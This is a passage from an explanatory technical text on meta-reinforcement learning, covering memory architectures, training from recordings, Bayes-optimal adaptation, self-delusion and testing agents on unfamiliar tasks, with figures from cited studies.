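An agent can score poorly even when its memory is large enough. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent scored well below the near-optimal Gittins method. When they trained the same network to copy the Gittins method's choices, it performed just as well as that method. So the memory could support the right strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. A developer can run the same check before enlarging the memory, if there is a good strategy to copy.

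Longer trials seem to make this search harder. On random tasks with ten states and five actions, the RL² agent beat every hand-designed method when trials had ten episodes, scoring 156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them. With 100 episodes, it fell behind, scoring 1,913.7 against 1,973.9.

**Transformer context.** A transformer keeps the individual steps of its history and uses attention to compare its current situation with each of them. It can therefore recover a specific event from far back without compressing its whole history into a fixed-size state. The computation needed for each decision grows with the number of steps in the context, so the total for a trial grows roughly with the square of its length.

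A full context also causes sudden forgetting. A robot cook might learn in its first hour that one hob is faulty. Once that hour drops out of the context, the robot may use the hob again, even though it is still faulty. In Rentschler and Roberts's grid, cutting the context from 1,024 to 256 tokens lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

Access to more detail doesn't guarantee better adaptation. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that RL² generally did no better with a transformer than with an LSTM in a ten-lever game.

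**Episodic recall.** An agent that clears its memory after each trial must explore again when an old task returns. In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave an LSTM agent a store for its past memory states. At the end of each trial, the agent saves its final state under a cue that identifies the task. When a similar cue appears, the agent retrieves the state saved under the closest matching cue and adds it to its current memory. This adds a third term, rₜ ∘ c_saved, to the LSTM's cell-state equation, where the gate rₜ controls how much of the saved state returns.

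In one experiment, the agent chose among ten levers, one of which gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%. Each trial lasted ten pulls and was cued by one of ten handwritten characters. Each character appeared in ten trials, drawn differently each time. With frozen weights, the agent at first did about as well as standard methods, then lost less reward each time a character returned. An agent without the store showed no such improvement. Performance fell to chance when the researchers supplied the saved state as an extra input instead of adding it to the network's memory.

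With such a store, clearing the LSTM alone no longer returns the agent to a known starting point. A state that formed in one kitchen could return months later in another that looks similar. A developer who wants a clean start also has to clear the store, as Ritter and colleagues did before pairing the cues with new levers.

**METTA's two-speed memory.** METTA's saved summaries are a later relative of episodic recall, although they last for only one trial. Within an episode, METTA relies on a faster memory, which is itself a small neural network with weights M. At each step, METTA turns the latest input into three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. It then adjusts M so that the small network comes closer to producing v when it receives k:

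Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − η∇ ½‖f(k; Mₜ₋₁) − v‖²

The step size η is learned in outer training. Next, the small network takes q as input and outputs a description of the episode so far. When the episode ends, METTA saves the last description as a summary and resets M. In later episodes, attention selects the most relevant summaries and combines them with the current description. The policy then uses this combination and the current state to choose an action.

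The term "frozen weights" therefore only partly describes METTA. Outer training fixes the weights used to choose actions and those that determine how M is initialized and updated, but M keeps changing during deployment. An inspector therefore has to treat M as part of the memory state.

Najar and colleagues tested METTA in a maze that gave a reward only at the goal. Each trial had ten episodes of up to 500 steps. They compared it with two transformer-based agents, TrMRL and ECET, partway through training:

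| | METTA | TrMRL | ECET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maze visited | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Overlap between consecutive episodes | 79% | 100% | 94% |
| Steps per episode | 195 | 373 | 427 |

Overlap alone would be a poor measure, because an agent that has found the goal should repeat its route. But the two transformer agents repeated routes that took about twice as many steps as METTA's.

On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, METTA succeeded more than half the time on kinds of tasks it had not seen in training. It beat other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. The agent could see the goal's position in these tests, so it mainly had to work out what kind of task it faced.

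Removing parts of METTA showed when each memory matters. Without the fast updates to M, performance dropped sharply in the maze but hardly changed on the Meta-World tasks with visible goals. When the arm had to push an object to a hidden goal, the version without fast updates started well behind and still hadn't caught up after 25 episodes. Without the summaries, success on one set of new Meta-World tasks stayed around 30%.

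The researchers also replaced the small network with a GRU and two other memories. All these versions learned the Meta-World training tasks well, but the GRU version did much worse on new kinds of task. A developer who compared only training scores would have missed the difference.

METTA is faster than TrMRL only when histories are long. METTA takes about 2.2 milliseconds per step regardless of history length, while TrMRL takes 1.1 milliseconds with a context of 100 steps and 9.2 with 500. At 500 steps, the two use almost the same amount of computer memory.

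METTA's developers ran all these comparisons. They used default settings for the rival methods and gave every method the same limited amount of training, so the results are stronger evidence that METTA trains quickly than that it would still outperform the others after longer training.

### Training from recorded data

RL² needs an environment in which the agent can practise during outer training. If a developer already has records of other agents at work, a transformer can instead learn to adapt by imitation. What it learns depends on which actions it imitates. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes this training in terms of two algorithms. One produces the history that the model takes as input, and the other, called the "expert", supplies the action that the model must predict.

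**Algorithm Distillation.** Laskin and colleagues imitated an algorithm in the process of learning. They trained a separate agent on each of many tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final skill. A transformer then learned to predict each next action from the preceding history, by minimising

−Σₜ log P(aₜ | history before t, current observation)

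Because the recorded agents improve over time, predicting their actions well requires predicting the improvement. At test time, the transformer starts with an empty context, which fills with its own attempts. It acts as the recorded agents would after a similar history, so it improves even though its weights are fixed.

The context has to be long enough to show improvement, and in tests of different lengths, near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. When Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer only on experts' actions, it failed to learn new tasks in most settings because the recordings contained no examples of improvement.

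One test environment was a dark room with an invisible key and an invisible door, which could be placed in 6,561 combinations of positions. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of these combinations and scored close to the maximum when tested on mostly new ones. In the dark rooms, it performed as well as an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, and in a 3D water maze its performance was within 13% of such an agent's.

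The copy can learn faster than the original. Many of the records came from agents that trained in parallel and shared their experience, so each agent's record shows more progress per attempt than the agent could have made alone. Developers can also keep only every tenth episode of a record, which trains the transformer to make larger improvements from one episode to the next. But the original algorithms ended with slightly higher scores. The training objective doesn't push the copy beyond the best behaviour in its records, and it also rewards the copy for reproducing the early mistakes.

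Imitation can be an advantage when the training tasks are misleading. In the ten-lever game, the good levers had odd numbers 95% of the time in training and even numbers 95% of the time in the test. The transformer imitated UCB, a method that tries levers whose value is still uncertain. UCB has no built-in preference for odd or even levers, and the transformer did almost as well as UCB in the test. RL² failed. It trains for reward on the training tasks, where preferring odd levers earned more reward.

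**Decision-Pretrained Transformers.** In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the best action rather than to imitate a learning process. Each training example contains some recorded experience D from a task, a state s, and the best action a* in that state. Training minimises −log P(a* | s, D). Because the transformer learns to predict a* and not the recorded actions, the experience can be poor or even random as long as a* is correct. The developer has to know the best action in every training task, which is easy in a simulated lever game but elsewhere may require first solving each task by other means.

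When the experience leaves several possibilities open, the model spreads its predictions over the actions that might be best. If it then draws its action from these predictions, it explores. In a five-lever game its exploration was on a par with that of hand-designed methods. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure is equivalent to posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. (Why trained agents resemble Bayesian ones is a wider question.)

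The model can do better than the algorithm that gathered its training data. In one experiment, the payouts of different levers followed a shared linear pattern, which the data-gathering algorithm did not use. The transformer still learned to use the pattern and performed as well as a method designed for such problems.

But a model that predicts the best action never takes an action that is useful only for the information it provides. In Wang and colleagues' game with eleven levers, one lever revealed the target but was never the best lever to pull, so it would never appear as a label. An ideal Decision-Pretrained Transformer would never pull it and would try the other ten in turn, earning an average of 11 units over five pulls, compared with 20.55 for Wang and colleagues' agent.

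The same model would also do badly on the two boxes in a one-episode trial. An expert who knows which box pays never chooses the safe option, so the model would always open a box and average 0.5 instead of 0.6. In a safety-critical task, the cautious action may likewise be right only because the agent is uncertain. Labels from an expert who knows the task would then teach the agent to take the risky action instead.

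The experiments in both papers used small problems. DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent learned by practice, as RL² agents do. Hoppmann and Scholz list automatic selection of training tasks among the key techniques behind it. Developers now also train language models across repeated attempts at a task.

In 2025, Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on recordings that contained only random actions. The model learned to estimate the value of each action instead of copying the actions. It needed neither labels for the best actions nor records of an algorithm improving. With the levers, it scored 0.704, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling.

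Once deployed, an agent trained from recordings builds its own history, and its choices may lead to histories unlike any in the data. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as a risk of their method, separate from the risk that the tasks will differ from those in training. A developer who trains from recordings to avoid dangerous practice still has to let the agent act in a simulator before release, because the developer cannot tell from the recordings which histories the agent will create.

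## Finding out what adaptation rule was learned

Once deployed, an agent can build up a history that no developer has seen. To predict what the agent will do after such a history, the developer needs to know its adaptation rule, meaning how each new experience changes its memory and how its memory determines its next action. In simple tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible rule and check how closely a trained network follows it.

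### Why good prediction requires Bayes' rule

The calculation is easiest for a network that only makes predictions. Ortega and colleagues start from the log-loss, which is high when the network gave a low probability to what actually happened. If π(τ) is the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence of observations τ, its loss on that sequence is −log π(τ). The average loss over all tasks θ, and over all sequences each task can produce, is

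Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) · (−log π(τ))

The network never sees θ, so π(τ) is the same whichever task produced the sequence. We can therefore add up the tasks first:

−Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ)

P(τ) is called the Bayesian mixture. It is the probability of each sequence for someone who knows the task distribution but not the current task. The loss now splits into two parts:

−Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ) + Σ_τ P(τ) log [P(τ) / π(τ)]

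The first part measures how unpredictable the sequences are, and no network can reduce it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if π(τ) equals P(τ) for every sequence, so only the mixture achieves the lowest possible loss.

To predict the next observation x after a history h, we divide the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one:

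P(x | h) = P(h, x) / P(h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) · P(x | θ, h)

This weighted average makes the task distribution act as a prior. Each task's weight is its posterior probability, P(θ | h) = P(θ) P(h | θ) / P(h), so a task gains weight when it made the history more probable than other tasks did.

Suppose each trial uses a new coin, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The mixture probability of a sequence with a heads and b tails is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. For heads, heads, tails, heads, this is 3! · 1! / 5! = 1/20. With another head added, it is 4! · 1! / 6! = 1/30. Dividing the second by the first gives 4/6, so after three heads in four flips the best prediction is a 67% chance of heads. This is the same (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2) formula as for a single lever.

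Training leads the network to this prediction because it matches how often heads follows those four flips. Out of 60,000 training trials, about 3,000 would begin with those flips, and about 2,000 of these would continue with heads. A network that predicts anything other than two thirds at that point has a higher average loss.

The network also doesn't need to store the order of the flips. Four flips can produce 16 sequences but only five pairs of counts, and the counts are a sufficient statistic. The ideal predictor is therefore a simple state machine, which moves between states as inputs arrive and gives an output in each state. Another head moves it from the state "three heads, one tail" to "four heads, one tail". These states can be drawn as a grid.

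Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. They plotted its memory states along the two directions in which the states varied most. The plot closely resembled the grid of counts, although they had not explicitly trained the network to count.

### When the result applies

The derivation describes the best possible predictor. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that a trained network can match this predictor only if some setting of its weights can produce the optimal predictions and training finds such a setting.

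The first condition requires memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions don't depend on the history cannot in general approach the mixture, however large it is. The argument also applies to a model that sees only a fixed number of recent observations, though they expect a longer window to bring it closer.

A third condition is that the tasks the agent meets after training come from the training distribution, since otherwise its prior is wrong.

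### From predicting to acting

For an agent that acts, the learned rule also depends on the training objective. Ortega and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the agent learns to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task, and samples its own actions from those predictions, the ideal result is Thompson sampling. If it learns to maximise reward over the whole trial, the ideal result is the Bayes-optimal agent.

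Suppose the left lever has paid 10 times in 18 pulls and the agent has never tried the right lever. With the uniform prior, the estimated payout rates are 0.55 for the left lever and 0.50 for the right, and there is a 45% chance that the right lever is better. A Thompson sampling agent therefore has a 45% chance of pulling the right lever next, no matter how many pulls remain.

The Bayes-optimal choice depends on how many pulls remain. With one pull remaining, the agent pulls the left lever, because it can't use anything it learns. With two remaining, it tries the right lever first. If that lever gives a reward, the agent's estimate for it rises to 0.67 and the agent pulls it again. If not, the agent switches to the left lever. Its expected total is 0.50 + ½(0.67) + ½(0.55) = 1.108, compared with 1.10 for pulling the left lever twice.

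For longer trials, the same calculation runs backwards from the final pull:

Q(a | n) = Σᵣ P(r | n, a) · [r + max Q(a′ | n′)]

Here n is the record of wins and losses, a is the lever, r is its payout, and n′ is the record after that payout. The maximum is over the next lever a′, and Q is zero after the trial ends. Because Q includes future rewards, the Bayes-optimal agent, unlike a Thompson sampling agent, can choose an action purely to gain information.

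A reviewer who knows which of these rules an agent approximates can predict when it will experiment. A Bayes-optimal agent stops experimenting near the end of the trial, while a Thompson sampling agent may still try a doubtful option on the last step. Ortega and colleagues also warn that Thompson sampling can be unstable, because an agent that updates after every step may keep switching between the strategies of different experts. The agent can avoid this by updating only after longer stretches of experience, such as whole episodes.

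### Comparing trained agents with the optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, the agent predicted the next observation. Three of these used coin flips, three used a random choice among three outcomes, and four used quantities drawn from exponential or normal distributions. The remaining four tasks were games with two levers, which paid either 0 or 1, or an amount drawn from a normal distribution, depending on the game. Each trial lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained LSTM agents on each task ten times, from different random starting points.

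The researchers first measured how differently the trained and optimal agents behaved. In the prediction tasks, they gave both agents the same observations and summed the KL divergence between their predictions over the 20 steps. In the lever games, they compared rewards rather than actions, because several policies can be equally good and comparing actions would count harmless differences as errors. They averaged both measures over 500 trials.

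By these measures, the trained agents were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. The ten runs behaved differently early in training but then converged on optimal behaviour. This is strong evidence for the theory in small tasks, but two agents can earn the same reward and still respond differently to the same history. The reward measure would miss such differences, and they might matter outside the training tasks.

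Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the agents worked in the same way internally. They adapted a test from computer science, in which one state machine simulates another if there is a consistent way to translate the second machine's states into states of the first. After any sequence of inputs, the translated states must still correspond, and the two machines must give the same outputs. Since they couldn't check every sequence, they used an approximate version:

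1. Give both agents the same inputs. In the lever games, the trained agent chose the levers, and the researchers fed its actions and rewards to the optimal agent too.
2. Summarise the network's memory, which held 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the lever games, by the two to four combinations that vary most. In the trained agents, these captured between 88% and 97% of the variation.
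3. Train a small separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new trials, measure how far the translated states are from the real ones. Then check whether the second agent, placed in the translated state, gives the same output as the first.

The researchers ran the test in both directions. When they translated the network's states into the optimal agent's states, the outputs agreed closely, so the optimal agent could simulate the network well. The network could not always simulate the optimal agent, because the outputs sometimes differed noticeably when they translated states in the other direction.

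Mikulik and colleagues think the network's memory keeps more than the minimal summary. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the optimal agent in the same state, because the counts are equal, but they may leave the network in different states. Translating both network states into the optimal agent's single state is easy. Translating in the other direction requires picking one network state for "two heads, one tail", which will be wrong for at least one of the sequences. Training doesn't push the network to merge such states as long as both lead to good predictions.

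The method may explain part of the mismatch. To translate from the optimal agent to the network, the researchers had to fill in all 64 or 512 memory values from only two to four numbers. They set every combination of memory values outside the main few to its average, which discarded any useful information in those combinations.

The test also shows why reading a quantity out of a network's memory is weak evidence about the rule it learned. In the lever games, even untrained networks often had states that translated well into the optimal agent's. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random network gives almost every history a different memory state. If so, a translator can recover the counts from that state even though the network doesn't use them. Evidence that a network learned the optimal agent's rule therefore also requires their outputs to agree.

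When no optimal solution is available, a developer can still look for unnecessary distinctions. For example, they can give the agent the same coin flips in several orders and compare its predictions, both immediately and after further flips. If order shouldn't matter but the predictions differ, the agent is not using the simple rule. Simulation tests can also compare two trained agents, because neither has to be optimal. In complex tasks, the main difficulty is finding test histories that cover enough of what an agent might experience.

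To test what happens when the network cannot represent the optimum, Mikulik and colleagues also replaced the LSTM with networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows badly reduced performance. Extending the window to the full 20 steps almost closed the gap in some tasks, but in others performance levelled off below the LSTM's.

### Optimal behaviour without a compact memory

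In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the simulation test to a wider range of tasks. One was the Tiger problem, in which one door hides a treasure and the other a tiger. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with the treasure and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can give up 1 point to listen for a clue about where the tiger is, but the clues are sometimes wrong.

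If clues are right 85% of the time, one clue is not enough to act on, because opening the door it points to would lose 6.5 on average. A second clue pointing to the same door raises the probability that the door is correct to 97% and the expected result to a gain of about 6.7. A second clue pointing to the other door brings the probability back to 50%. The agent therefore needs to remember only how many more clues have pointed to one door than to the other.

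An ordinary RL² agent has to learn what to remember from reward alone. Kuo and colleagues compared it with an agent that had a separate memory module. This module was a recurrent network that they trained to predict the next observation and reward, and it passed its summary of the history through a narrow layer. A second network chose actions using only that summary, and they trained only this second network to maximize reward.

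Both kinds of agent could play optimally on some tasks, but even then the predictive agent's summary matched the optimal belief state more closely. In the two-lever game, its summary came closest in both directions of the simulation test. In tasks where the agent had to seek out information, only the predictive agents learned the optimal policy. Kuo and colleagues also found that better summaries led to better generalisation.

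These results limit the Bayesian account in two ways. An agent can act like a Bayesian even if its memory is hard to read as a set of probabilities. And when an agent must first give up reward to get information that lets it earn more later, reward training may not reach the optimum. Adding a prediction objective can help with both problems, although researchers could confirm this only in tasks where they already knew the correct beliefs.

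### When the task changes without notice

In most of the tasks above, the hidden facts stay fixed throughout a trial. Genewein and colleagues studied sequences of zeros and ones in which the chance of a one could change abruptly, with no signal to the network.

If the chance of a one can switch partway through a sequence, the total counts of ones and zeros are no longer enough to predict the next symbol. Suppose a sequence has ten ones followed by five zeros, and a switch after the tenth symbol is as probable beforehand as no switch. With a uniform prior on each chance of a one, the sequence is 728 times as probable if there was a switch, so the best estimate of the chance that the next symbol is a one is about 14%. If the first ten symbols instead contain seven ones and the last five contain three, the totals are the same, but a switch is slightly less probable than no switch, and the best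 estimate is 62%.

A truly optimal predictor has to consider every possible set of switching points, so researchers know efficient exact methods for only a few switching patterns. Genewein and colleagues used two of these methods as standards. The first, Partition Tree Weighting, assumes a 50% chance of a switch halfway through the sequence, then a 50% chance halfway through each half, and so on. The second, LIN, averages over all ways of dividing the sequence. A third standard was an oracle that knew the switching points but not the new probabilities.

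Genewein and colleagues trained ten copies each of plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers, then tested them on 10,000 sequences of 256 symbols. The best copies of each type came close to optimal on their own training distributions, except that the plain recurrent network did slightly worse on the tree-structured switches. With LIN's switches, every copy of every network matched the exact method almost perfectly. When switches came every 20 symbols, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as the oracle.

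The networks also acquired the assumptions built into their training data. On a different pattern of switches, the networks trained on LIN's data lost about as much as the LIN method. This match is better evidence of a shared prior than good scores on familiar data, because many different rules could achieve those scores.

The networks had learned only approximations of the exact method. On sequences longer than those in training, up to 4,096 symbols, they all fell further behind it as the sequences grew. The LSTMs, with and without a stack, degraded least. The guarantees that mathematicians have proved for the exact methods don't apply to any of the networks.

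An agent that can infer when its surroundings have switched can recover quickly, but it may also discard good evidence if something makes a switch seem likely. Genewein and colleagues suggest this could help explain prompt injection, in which text planted in a language model's input redirects its behaviour. They did not test this explanation, and their experiments used only binary symbols and four patterns of switching.

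### Which prior did the network learn?

Experiments with transformers also support the Bayesian account. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes tests on a mixture of task types for which the optimal predictions have an exact formula. The gap between the transformer and the Bayesian predictor generally shrank with more training prompts or longer contexts. The transformer's implied estimates of the hidden parameters also behaved like Bayesian ones, and the gap to a Bayesian reference predictor almost vanished after three or four examples.

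However, two networks can make the same prediction now and different ones later. Suppose one network predicts as if a coin is certainly fair, while another predicts as if it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both predict a 50% chance of heads on the first flip. After one head, the first still predicts 50%, but the second predicts 100%. This difference after new evidence is what matters for a safety test.

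Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tried to recover the whole prior and posterior implied by a network's predictions. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, needs no access to the network's internals. For a coin, it works as follows:

1. Give the network some flips, or none.
2. Draw the next flip from the network's prediction, add it to the sequence, and repeat many times.
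3. Calculate the share of heads in the completed sequence.
4. Start again from the same flips and build up a distribution of these shares.

In a long sequence, the share of heads approaches the coin's hidden chance of heads. The spread of shares across repeated runs therefore shows the uncertainty about that chance implied by the network's predictions. Starting with no flips gives the implied prior, and starting with some gives the posterior. In a test with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the result closely matched the exact Bayesian answer.

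Aswadi and colleagues then used the method to find out whether networks had memorised their training tasks. The tasks involved draws of coloured balls from an urn, linear relationships between numbers, or sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. For each type, they sampled a limited set of training tasks from a much broader distribution. They compared each network with two Bayesian predictors, one whose prior contained only the training tasks and one whose prior was the broad distribution.

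With few training tasks (eight in the first two settings and four in the third), the networks' posteriors on familiar inputs matched those of the memorising predictor. As the number of tasks grew, the posteriors moved towards those of the generalising predictor. Earlier researchers had found this shift by comparing predictions. The shift departs from the simple theory, because memorising is still optimal for the training tasks, even when there are many.

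The amount of training also mattered. With 32 tasks in the first two settings and eight in the third, the networks first approached the generalising predictor, then moved towards memorising as training continued. This brought them closer to the optimum for their training tasks but further from a rule suited to new ones. A developer therefore can't infer a network's prior from the list of training tasks, and should check it again after further training.

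In the linear setting with eight training tasks, an unfamiliar input produced a posterior that matched neither predictor, and this result remains unexplained. Either the network was following some other rule, or the method had failed. The method relies on the network's own continuations eventually behaving like data from a fixed hidden task, and Aswadi and colleagues could not verify this for trained transformers. They also don't know whether the method would work on large language models.

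### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

A network can be an excellent Bayesian predictor of an expert and still go wrong when it acts in the expert's place. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this problem self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A network learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their results.

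The recordings don't show where the prize is before the expert opens a box, so the network correctly predicts a 50% chance that the expert will open each one. Once the expert opens box 1, the network can predict with certainty that the prize is there, because the expert would not have opened that box otherwise. When the network chooses instead, it might draw box 1 at random and add this choice to its history. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, just as it would for the expert, although the true chance is still 50%.

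The expert's action carried information about where the prize was because the expert knew the answer, but the network's own action carries none. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, the correct calculation replaces P(θ | a) with P(θ | do(a)), where "do" means that the action came from outside the process that produced the recordings. In this example, P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ), so the agent should learn nothing from its choice of box, only from what it finds inside.

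The error can grow over repeated actions. In a second example, one of five levers pays 75% of the time and each of the others pays 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. This should divide the odds that lever 3 rather than lever 1 is best by three. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were best than if lever 1 were. An agent that treats its own pull as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six, so the odds double after a failure. If all five levers started out equally likely to be best, the agent's probability for lever 3 would rise from 20% to 33%.

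Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues published three runs of 20 pulls for each way of treating past actions. With the mistaken treatment, the agent settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. In one of those, it pulled lever 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it earned only five rewards in total. With the correct treatment, the agent tried more levers, and in all three runs it pulled the best one at least four times in the last five rounds. These runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to measure how often it causes failure.

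A robot cook could make the same mistake. Suppose it learns from recordings of chefs who know which hob is faulty and never use it, so every hob turned on in the recordings is safe. If the robot turns on a hob without knowing which one is faulty, it could treat its own choice as evidence that the hob is safe.

The proposed remedy, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, is to let the agent act during training while an expert supplies corrections. At each step, the agent predicts what the expert would do and samples its action from that prediction. The expert, who knows the task, then shows what they would have done in that situation. Training penalises the agent for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the agent's own action stays in the history. Because the agent chose that action without knowing the task, the network learns not to treat such actions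 as evidence about the task. For observations, the network trains on what actually happened, as in ordinary prediction.

RL² agents should avoid this error, because they train on histories that contain their own actions. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer can also avoid it, even when it trains on an expert's labels, if whoever chose the actions in its recorded experience did not know the task. The risk is greatest when the recorded actions depend on something the network can't see.

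People often know things that they leave out of what they write. A network trained only to continue their text may therefore treat a false statement it generated itself as evidence from an informed writer. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that wrongly says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction, and then repeats the error. They add that training a new model on such output would reinforce the mistakes. The effect of treating its own output as evidence is small when the network's observations already make the hidden facts clear.

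The problem was still open in 2021 for developers who have only recordings. If the agent acts differently from the recorded expert, the rest of that recording doesn't show what would happen next. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a different hidden task. Collecting more recordings does not solve this, so the developer has to add assumptions about what the expert knew.

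## Testing on unfamiliar tasks

A trained agent can match a Bayes-optimal agent only on tasks from its training distribution, and tasks in deployment often come from outside it. Developers therefore report results on "unseen" tasks, but that word can mean at least four different tests, and an agent can pass some and fail others.

| Test | Coin game | Robot cook |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the training distribution | A new coin, with its bias drawn as in training | A new kitchen from the same simulator |
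| Longer trials | 200 flips, after training on 20 | A month in one kitchen, after training on single days |
| Shifted parameters | A coin more biased than any in training | A hob hotter than any in training |
| New kinds of rule | A coin that alternates between heads and tails | A hob that heats only some pans, after training on hobs that heat them all |

The standard test uses new tasks drawn from the training distribution. In Hoppmann and Scholz's formal version, developers set whole tasks aside before training, let the trained agent adapt to each one, and then score it. Success shows that the agent did not simply memorise its training tasks, provided the test tasks differ from them in more than labels. It is only weak evidence that the agent can handle rare tasks. For example, if a kind of kitchen makes up one in 1,000 of the distribution, about 37% of tests that use 1,000 kitchens will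 not include it. The tests also never include kitchens that the simulator cannot generate.

When a trial runs longer than those in training, the agent can reach memory states that it never reached before. Mikulik and colleagues trained agents on trials of 20 steps and showed a few trials of 30 steps in which they still behaved almost exactly like the optimal agent. This is good evidence that the agents can handle 30 steps, but weak evidence that they could handle 3,000. If an agent fails in a longer trial, it may be losing evidence, or it may have learned to stop exploring by step 20 because training trials ended then and left no time to use new information. To tell these apart, a developer can make the agent take a few informative actions late in the trial. If it uses the results well, its memory still works and the problem is too little exploration.

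In a shifted-parameter test, the kind of rule stays the same but a hidden value moves outside the training range. Success shows that the agent can handle a shift of that size in that direction. It does not always show that the agent adapted, because a fixed habit can also succeed if the shift leaves the best behaviour unchanged. For example, the best way to cook rice may be the same on a hotter hob. Testing a memoryless agent on the same tasks shows whether a fixed habit is enough.

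New kinds of rule are the hardest test. Suppose an agent predicts coin flips from its counts of heads and tails. On a coin that strictly alternates, it will predict 50% after ten heads and ten tails, although the next flip is certain. More flips won't help, because the counts leave out the order. The same agent could handle thousands of flips of an ordinary coin with any bias. Success on a new kind of rule is the best evidence of the four that the agent can learn something its designers did not prepare it for, but it covers only the rules in the test. (ARC-AGI-3 puts language-model agents through games whose rules they must discover.)

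In every test, evaluators should separate the score on the first episode from the improvement over later ones. A high first score can come from skills learned in training, so only the improvement shows adaptation. Neither measure shows whether the agent would pursue the intended goal in a setting where that goal and the training reward require different behavior.

### The wrong prior in numbers

Coins make it possible to calculate how a badly chosen training distribution affects an ideal learner. Suppose developers draw each training coin's chance of heads from a Beta(a, b) distribution. After h heads in n flips, the best prediction for the next flip is

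(a + h) / (a + b + n)

Beta(1, 1) makes all biases equally likely and gives (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) as the predicted probability of heads on the next flip. Beta(10, 10) favours coins near fair, with about 93% of biases between 0.3 and 0.7. A third team might draw biases uniformly between 0 and 0.7.

Now give each agent a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, and suppose that 19 of the first 20 flips are heads.

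| Training coins | Prediction after 19 heads in 20 flips | Flips needed to reach a prediction of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all biases equally likely | 0.91 | About 16 |
| Beta(10, 10), mostly near fair | 0.725 | About 160 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 0.7 | 0.66 | Never |

The second agent is working as trained. About one in 1,000 of its training trials would contain 19 heads in the first 20 flips, and in those trials the next flip would land heads 72.5% of the time. Its prediction is therefore right for its training coins, though wrong for this one. It will eventually learn this coin's bias, but if the "coin" is whether a hob overheats, needing 160 uses instead of 16 would mean many more burnt pans.

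The third agent is worse off because the biases in its prior never exceed 0.7. An ideal learner with this prior averages over those biases, so it never predicts heads with a probability above 0.7, however many flips it sees. A real network might, because fewer than one in a billion of its training trials would contain 95 heads in 100 flips, and training therefore hardly constrains its prediction after such a history. Its prediction could stay near 0.7, rise to 0.95 or do something else, and the developer has to run the network to find out.

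But if most coins in deployment are near fair, the first agent's wider prior will make it overreact to short streaks. After four heads in five flips, it predicts heads with probability 0.71, while the second agent predicts heads with probability 0.56.

### Alchemy: failing on familiar ground

Wrong priors explain failures outside the training distribution, but strong agents also failed within it on a DeepMind benchmark. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D game in which a player uses twelve potions to make three stones more valuable, then drops them in a cauldron for points. Each stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and how a stone's value depends on its appearance. The chemistry stays fixed for a trial of ten one-minute episodes and then changes.

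All 167,424 possible chemistries share some regularities. For example, potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so a player who finds out what the red potion does also knows what the green one does. An agent that learns these regularities in outer training can work out a new chemistry from a few experiments.

Because the researchers knew exactly how the game generates chemistries, they could build an ideal observer, which tracks every chemistry consistent with the evidence and plans the best actions for the rest of the episode. The low baseline is a random player, which dips a stone in random potions until it is worth 15 points, then starts on the next stone.

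| Player | Average score per trial |
|---|---|
| Player told the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Transformer agent, 3D game | 156.2 |
| Transformer agent, symbolic game | 155.4 |
| Random player | 145.7 |
| LSTM agent, 3D game | 140.2 |

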